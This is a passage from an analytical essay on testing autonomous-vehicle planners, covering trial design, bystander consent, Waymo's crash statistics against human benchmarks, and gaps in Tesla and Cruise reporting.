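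The plan should state the largest acceptable increase in risk for each group. A non-inferiority test would then check whether any increase is smaller than that limit. The test would have very little power for pedestrian injuries, because each version would have only about three crashes that injured pedestrians in 116 million miles. The evaluation of pedestrian risk would therefore have to rely mostly on conflicts with pedestrians.

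### Stages before the full trial

In the first stage, silent running, the new planner receives live sensor data and computes trajectories while the old planner drives. This can reveal braking for phantom objects, software faults and strange trajectories near a stopped school bus, without exposing anyone to them. But the test is open-loop, so it can't show how people would respond if the car followed the new planner's trajectories.

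In supervised driving, the new planner controls the car and a trained person can take over. The trial then includes real reactions from other road users, although they may behave differently when they see someone in the driver's seat. When the person takes over, engineers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. They have to estimate it by simulation, which brings back the errors that the trial is meant to measure.

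The next step is a limited release without a human driver. *Bayesian causal inference in automotive software engineering and online evaluation* (2022) describes a small release of energy-saving software that also affected engine control. The developers didn't want to put safety-related software into a large group, so they gave it to 38 vehicles and compared them with 1,100 others. They had to adjust for 14 differences in the vehicles and how they were used. A robotaxi company can avoid most of that adjustment by choosing the few cars for the release at random each day.

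A limited release can rule out only large increases in risk. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is at most 0.77 per million miles. Waymo's vehicles have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, and a fleet with that rate would have only about a 7% chance of covering 3.9 million miles without one. A rule requiring no injuries would therefore reject most planners as good as the current one.

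Road miles don't have to be the only evidence. In a mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher replying to Kalra and Paddock argued that driving without accidents should add to developers' prior confidence. The researcher warned that the final confidence still depends heavily on the starting level.

### People who did not agree to take part

Lambertenghi and colleagues note that road testing exposes people to the failures it is meant to find. Passengers can read about the trial and choose another car, but cyclists sharing the road don't have that choice. Even the people in the vehicles may know little about the trial. In *Size matters?* (2021), drivers took part in a software experiment without receiving its details.

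The best argument for going ahead with the trial is that companies already change their software without asking pedestrians. If a company would otherwise install the new planner in every car, a randomised trial exposes fewer people to it and makes harm easier to detect. This argument fails if the company would otherwise keep the old planner. It is also weaker for an ethics-weighted planner than for an ordinary update, because an ethics-weighted planner may deliberately move risk from one person to another, as in the wide pass around a cyclist.

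The trial can't get consent from everyone on a street, so a public body has to decide on their behalf. That body should be able to stop the trial, and should hear from cyclists, disabled people and residents before approving the ethical weights. The city can publish the streets, dates and complaint procedure without revealing which version each car is running. It can also exclude streets near schools, but the results then wouldn't apply there. Kalra and Paddock suggest that developers, insurers, government and consumers share liability in pilot studies. However liability is divided, an injured pedestrian shouldn't have to prove which planner was at fault to receive compensation.

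The share of cars running the new version is also an ethical choice. If the new planner drove 10% of the miles instead of half, it would cover about 55 million miles instead of 116 million, but the whole trial would need 553 million miles and last more than two and a half years. If the new planner is 30% safer, the longer trial would lead to about 146 more crashes than running the faster trial and then switching the fleet. If it is more dangerous, the smaller share would expose fewer people each week, but the danger would take longer to detect. Starting at 10% and moving to half after the first safety checks is a reasonable compromise.

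### What would count as confirmation

Suppose the simulator predicted a 30% reduction in crashes, and the plan counts any reduction from 20% to 40% on the road as a match in size. The conclusion depends on where the 95% interval for the road reduction falls. A negative reduction means more crashes with the new planner.

| Interval for the reduction on the road | Transfer of direction | Transfer of size |
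|---|---|---|
| 22% to 38% | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| 10% to 45% | Confirmed | Undecided |
| 3% to 17% | Confirmed | Refuted, effect too small |
| 43% to 58% | Confirmed | Refuted, effect too large |
| −12% to 14% | Undecided | Refuted |
| −15% to 35% | Undecided | Undecided |
| −40% to −5% | Refuted | Refuted |

The second row is the most likely outcome if the prediction is right and each version drives 116 million miles. A much smaller trial would often produce the result in the sixth row, which a company shouldn't present as proof that the planners are equally safe.

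The same table applies to severity-weighted harm and to each group, with a separate predicted reduction and margin for each, so the verdicts may differ. If crashes fall by 30% while conflicts with pedestrians rise beyond the agreed limit, the simulator's prediction held for crashes but not for pedestrian conflicts, and the city should reject the planner in its current form.

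## Reading the crash record of driverless fleets

Until a company runs such a trial, the main evidence from real streets is the crash record of fleets that already carry passengers. This evidence compares automated vehicles with human drivers, not one planner with another. Most of it concerns Waymo because other American operators publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage.

### The insurance institute's study

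*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines crashes from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. In that period, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles with no human driver, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Both totals exclude freeways.

Choosing comparable crashes was hard because companies had to report any physical contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often don't report minor scrapes. Teoh and colleagues removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents involving Waymo and other operators. They then dropped incidents that happened off public roads, under manual control or without a real crash.

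For the remaining 736 incidents, the three researchers read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and well-known brand. They always counted incidents in which an airbag deployed, but usually didn't count those in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two researchers had to agree on the answer, and they discussed cases where all three disagreed. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents, 64 of which involved a Waymo car without a human driver.

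That gives Waymo 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. The reduction is 68%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%, but it varies between cities:

| Urban area | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
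| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Austin's two crashes are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Even San Francisco's interval is wide, from roughly 4% to 58% fewer crashes than human drivers.

The mix of cities hardly affects the overall result. Phoenix accounts for 56% of Waymo's miles and 43% of the human miles. Weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city lowers the human average from 4.06 to 3.84, and the reduction becomes 67%.

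The study's rates per mile also help show whether automated cars cause rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the interval just includes no difference. Waymo's cars rear-ended the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, based on two crashes.

### Waymo's figures for 271 million miles

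Waymo (2026) published its latest figures on 24 September. They cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June, excluding freeways, and compare Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
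| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| An injured cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

Waymo shows its intervals on charts but doesn't give the numbers. The intervals in the table are calculated from the crash counts, with the human rates treated as exact. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not for a badly chosen benchmark.

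The first row is the closest this record comes to measuring tail risk. Serious injuries fell by more than injuries in general, which suggests that Waymo's cars don't replace many minor crashes with a few severe ones. But Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the crash as "unknown" when it can't get the report in time, so the count of three could rise.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has driven too few miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but human drivers would have had only about one over that distance.

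### Which human drivers?

Teoh and colleagues found a smaller reduction in San Francisco than in Phoenix or Los Angeles. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. Much of this disagreement comes from the human benchmark. These are injury crashes per million miles, with fatal crashes included:

| City | Waymo's rate to June 2026 | Waymo's human benchmark | The same benchmark without unreported crashes | Human rate in Teoh and colleagues |
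|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

Waymo raises the police figures to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report. The fourth column removes that adjustment by multiplying by 0.68. The two human rates then nearly agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's human rate is still more than three times the other.

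The two benchmarks cover different streets. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places. Waymo starts with county data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. In *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (Turnbull, 2026), Waymo researcher Kristofer Kusano also describes filtering the human data by vehicle type and road type.

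Waymo's method is better in principle, because a car that drives all day in a dense city centre should be compared with human drivers there. But with the wider area's human rate of 1.28, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 48% instead of 90%. The 48% figure is probably too low, since Waymo's own rate includes minor injuries that nobody would have reported to the police.

The benchmark matters even more for cyclists. Teoh and colleagues counted three cyclist crashes for Waymo, a rate 19% above the human one, with an interval from 62% below the human rate to 3.7 times as high. At the human rate in their study, people would have had about 14 police-reported cyclist crashes in 271.3 million miles, far fewer than the 65 injury crashes Waymo estimates for human drivers. Waymo's nine crashes would then be a reduction of about a third, which could easily be due to chance. For pedestrians,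 the expected number would be 23, and Waymo's seven crashes would still be a clear improvement.

I think the true reduction for cyclists is closer to Waymo's figure, because the wider urban areas include many suburban roads where few people cycle. The evidence for pedestrians depends much less on the benchmark.

A separate objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this average doesn't by itself make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that there is no suitable public mileage data for sober drivers or taxi drivers.

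According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage insurance claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than drivers overall. Compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the older cars in the overall comparison explain very little of Waymo's advantage.

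### Slow streets and empty cars

In the institute's study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human figure rises only to 10% if crashes with an unknown speed limit are left out. Quartz (2026) reports a related objection from analysts, that the cars travel only on pre-mapped urban roads.

These percentages don't show how much the slower streets helped Waymo, because nobody has matching mileage by speed limit. Slow streets make crashes milder, but dense city streets produce more crashes per mile. Waymo's adjustment by district deals with part of the problem, but it doesn't separate a quiet side street from a fast main road in the same district, or midday from midnight.

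The effect of empty cars is easier to assess. About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's sample had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined this effect in federal reports from all operators, using crashes with at least a minor visible injury, a towed vehicle or a deployed airbag. Somebody was injured in 66% of such crashes among human drivers, compared with 28% among driverless cars overall and 44% among driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap between human drivers and driverless cars.

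Waymo answers that its injury figures include people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes with an airbag deployment fell by 82%, the same drop as for injury crashes. This makes empty seats an unlikely explanation for most of the improvement. But any injuries that empty seats do prevent are not evidence of how well the planner drives.

### Crashes that nobody reported

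The reasonable-person test greatly affected the institute's result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 contacts of any kind on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. If all of them counted, Waymo would appear to crash 83% more often than people do.

The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 contacts they judged too minor. An error of that size is hard to believe, but a smaller one is possible. The federal reports mention police involvement in 68% of the "yes" cases, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the "no" cases. Teoh and colleagues infer that their count of reportable crashes is, if anything, too high.

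I don't think that follows, because the "no" group is so large. Across all operators, those percentages imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, compared with the 159 the researchers counted. Applying them to Waymo's driverless cars gives about 83 crashes instead of 64, and a reduction of 59% instead of 68%. Police may also be quicker to attend a minor crash when a robotaxi is involved, so 59% is probably close to a lower limit for the reduction.

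Jang found another reason to expect some undercounting. Operators write the crash descriptions themselves and often leave things out. When Jang used a language model to apply a similar reportability test, it classified 46% of the crashes with a named police agency as unreportable, because their descriptions mentioned neither the police nor anything else that would make a crash reportable.

Crash reports also leave out harm without a collision. A Waymo car that blocks an ambulance doesn't appear in these figures at all.

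### Fleets that publish little

Cruise, owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that passed the reasonable-person test, but Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they had no mileage data. Cruise stopped driverless service in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. One such crash would barely change a fleet's average crash rate, though this one was severe enough to end the service.

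Jang's method doesn't need mileage data because it compares types of crash. For every 100 of the more serious rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit a driverless car, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit another vehicle. Among human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Excluding the dominant operator's crashes, the figure is 14, but the interval runs from 0 to 45. This result is encouraging for the other fleets, although it doesn't show how often they crash.

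In July 2026, Tesla announced 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By mid-October, it was reporting no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles since January, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. A fleet with Waymo's injury rate would have about a 12% chance of recording no injuries over that distance, so Tesla's record doesn't establish that its cars are safer than Waymo's.

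Tesla's total of 3.11 million robotaxi miles leaves out trips with a safety monitor on board, but the federal file of 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes includes some crashes from those trips. Dividing the crashes by the miles would therefore not give a valid rate. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter, claims that the robotaxis' crashes are growing faster than their mileage, but this is hard to check for the same reason.

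The median speed before those 43 crashes was 1 mph, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Four other crashes involved Cybercabs with test drivers, and two of those crashes involved minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of all four as confidential.

IIHS president David Harkey said in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the present data system can't support continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their mileage by month, place and type of supervision.

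### Whether city-wide injuries have fallen

Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox* argues that Waymo hasn't made whole cities safer. San Francisco recorded 2,896 traffic injuries in 2023 and 2,907 in 2025, a rise of 0.4% (the article says 2.6%). Deaths rose from 26 to 27. In Phoenix, 80 pedestrians died in 2019 and 109 in 2023.

These totals can't show much about Waymo, whose cars drove only about 0.05% of the non-freeway miles in its urban areas in 2024. Its share was higher within San Francisco. If that share reached 2%, every Waymo mile replaced a human one, and Waymo's cars caused 80% fewer injuries than the drivers they replaced, the city would have about 46 fewer injuries a year. That is less than the standard deviation of the difference between two annual totals of this size, which is about 76 from chance alone.

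The article's better argument is that robotaxis may add traffic by drawing passengers from buses and trains or encouraging trips people wouldn't otherwise take. Waymo replies that its cars prevent more than 80% of injury crashes, so they would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

Waymo has about 18% as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers. It therefore reduces total injury crashes if more than about 18% of its miles replace human driving. Below that share, it adds to them. A fleet that took all its passengers from buses, for example, would add car crashes. Waymo says it wants to replace trips in private cars, but Streetsblog notes that the company offered no evidence that it is doing so.

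### Did simulated results predict the road record?

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, an early safety report by Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, allows a rough check. It covers 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019 and the first nine months of 2020. A trained operator sat behind the wheel for all but 65,000 of those miles. When operators took over, Waymo simulated what would have happened if they hadn't. Engineers estimated the severity of simulated collisions from the object struck and the speed and angle of impact, according to VentureBeat.

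The cars had 18 real contacts, and the simulations added 29. Together they come to 7.7 contacts per million miles, close to the 7.4 that Waymo's driverless cars later had in the institute's data. The real contacts alone, at 3.0 per million miles, would have been a poor forecast of that later rate.

Some of this agreement must be luck. The later miles include driving in San Francisco and Los Angeles, Waymo had changed its software many times, and the earlier rate could be anywhere from 5.7 to 10.2 given chance variation alone. Most of the contacts were also minor. Still, the simulations seem to have corrected quite well for the operators' interventions, at least in estimating how often the cars would touch something.

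Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. On real roads, Waymo has 97% fewer single-vehicle injury crashes than human drivers and 96% fewer at intersections, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear crashes, where the driver behind is often at fault. The simulations correctly predicted the kind of crash that would fall most, but the road record isn't yet enough to test their figures for fatal crashes.

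In collision avoidance tests it described in 2022, Waymo compared its software with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. Road data can't confirm the results because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

A search found no later study that published a simulated crash rate before a release and then compared it with the rate on the road. Waymo describes its road data as after-the-fact validation of its safety process. The low crash rates suggest that its release decisions have been good overall, but they don't show whether its simulator correctly predicted the difference between any two software versions.

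### Why the record can't isolate the planner

Waymo's cars differ from human drivers in many ways. They have sensors facing in every direction, don't get drunk or tired, are designed to obey speed limits and can ask remote staff for help. Any of these differences could lower the crash rate even if the planner doesn't limit tail risk or weigh other people's safety. Similarly, Li and Okhrin's selfish planner lowered the risk to others in simulation.

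Waymo's larger reduction in injury crashes for pedestrians doesn't prove that its cars give them ethical priority, because a fleet that treats everybody's risk alike could produce the same figures. Injury crashes fell by 93% for pedestrians and 82% overall, but front-to-rear crashes pull the overall reduction down. Without them, it is 89%, between the reductions for cyclists and pedestrians.

We can't rule out ethical weighting from the crash record either, because crash counts don't show what is in a planner's cost function. A commercial planner may already give extra weight to pedestrians.

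### Ethics-weighted planners in public traffic

After publishing its planner in 2023, Geisslinger's group in Munich planned to test it on the road with EDGAR, the university's research car. A search found no report that the group or anyone else has driven a car with an ethics-weighted planner in public traffic. It also found no road measurements for such a planner, including crashes, conflicts or the space it leaves when passing cyclists.

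One research car would cover far too few miles to produce a useful crash rate, but a few hundred encounters with cyclists would be enough to measure how much room the car leaves them and how often the driver behind pulls out to pass the car.
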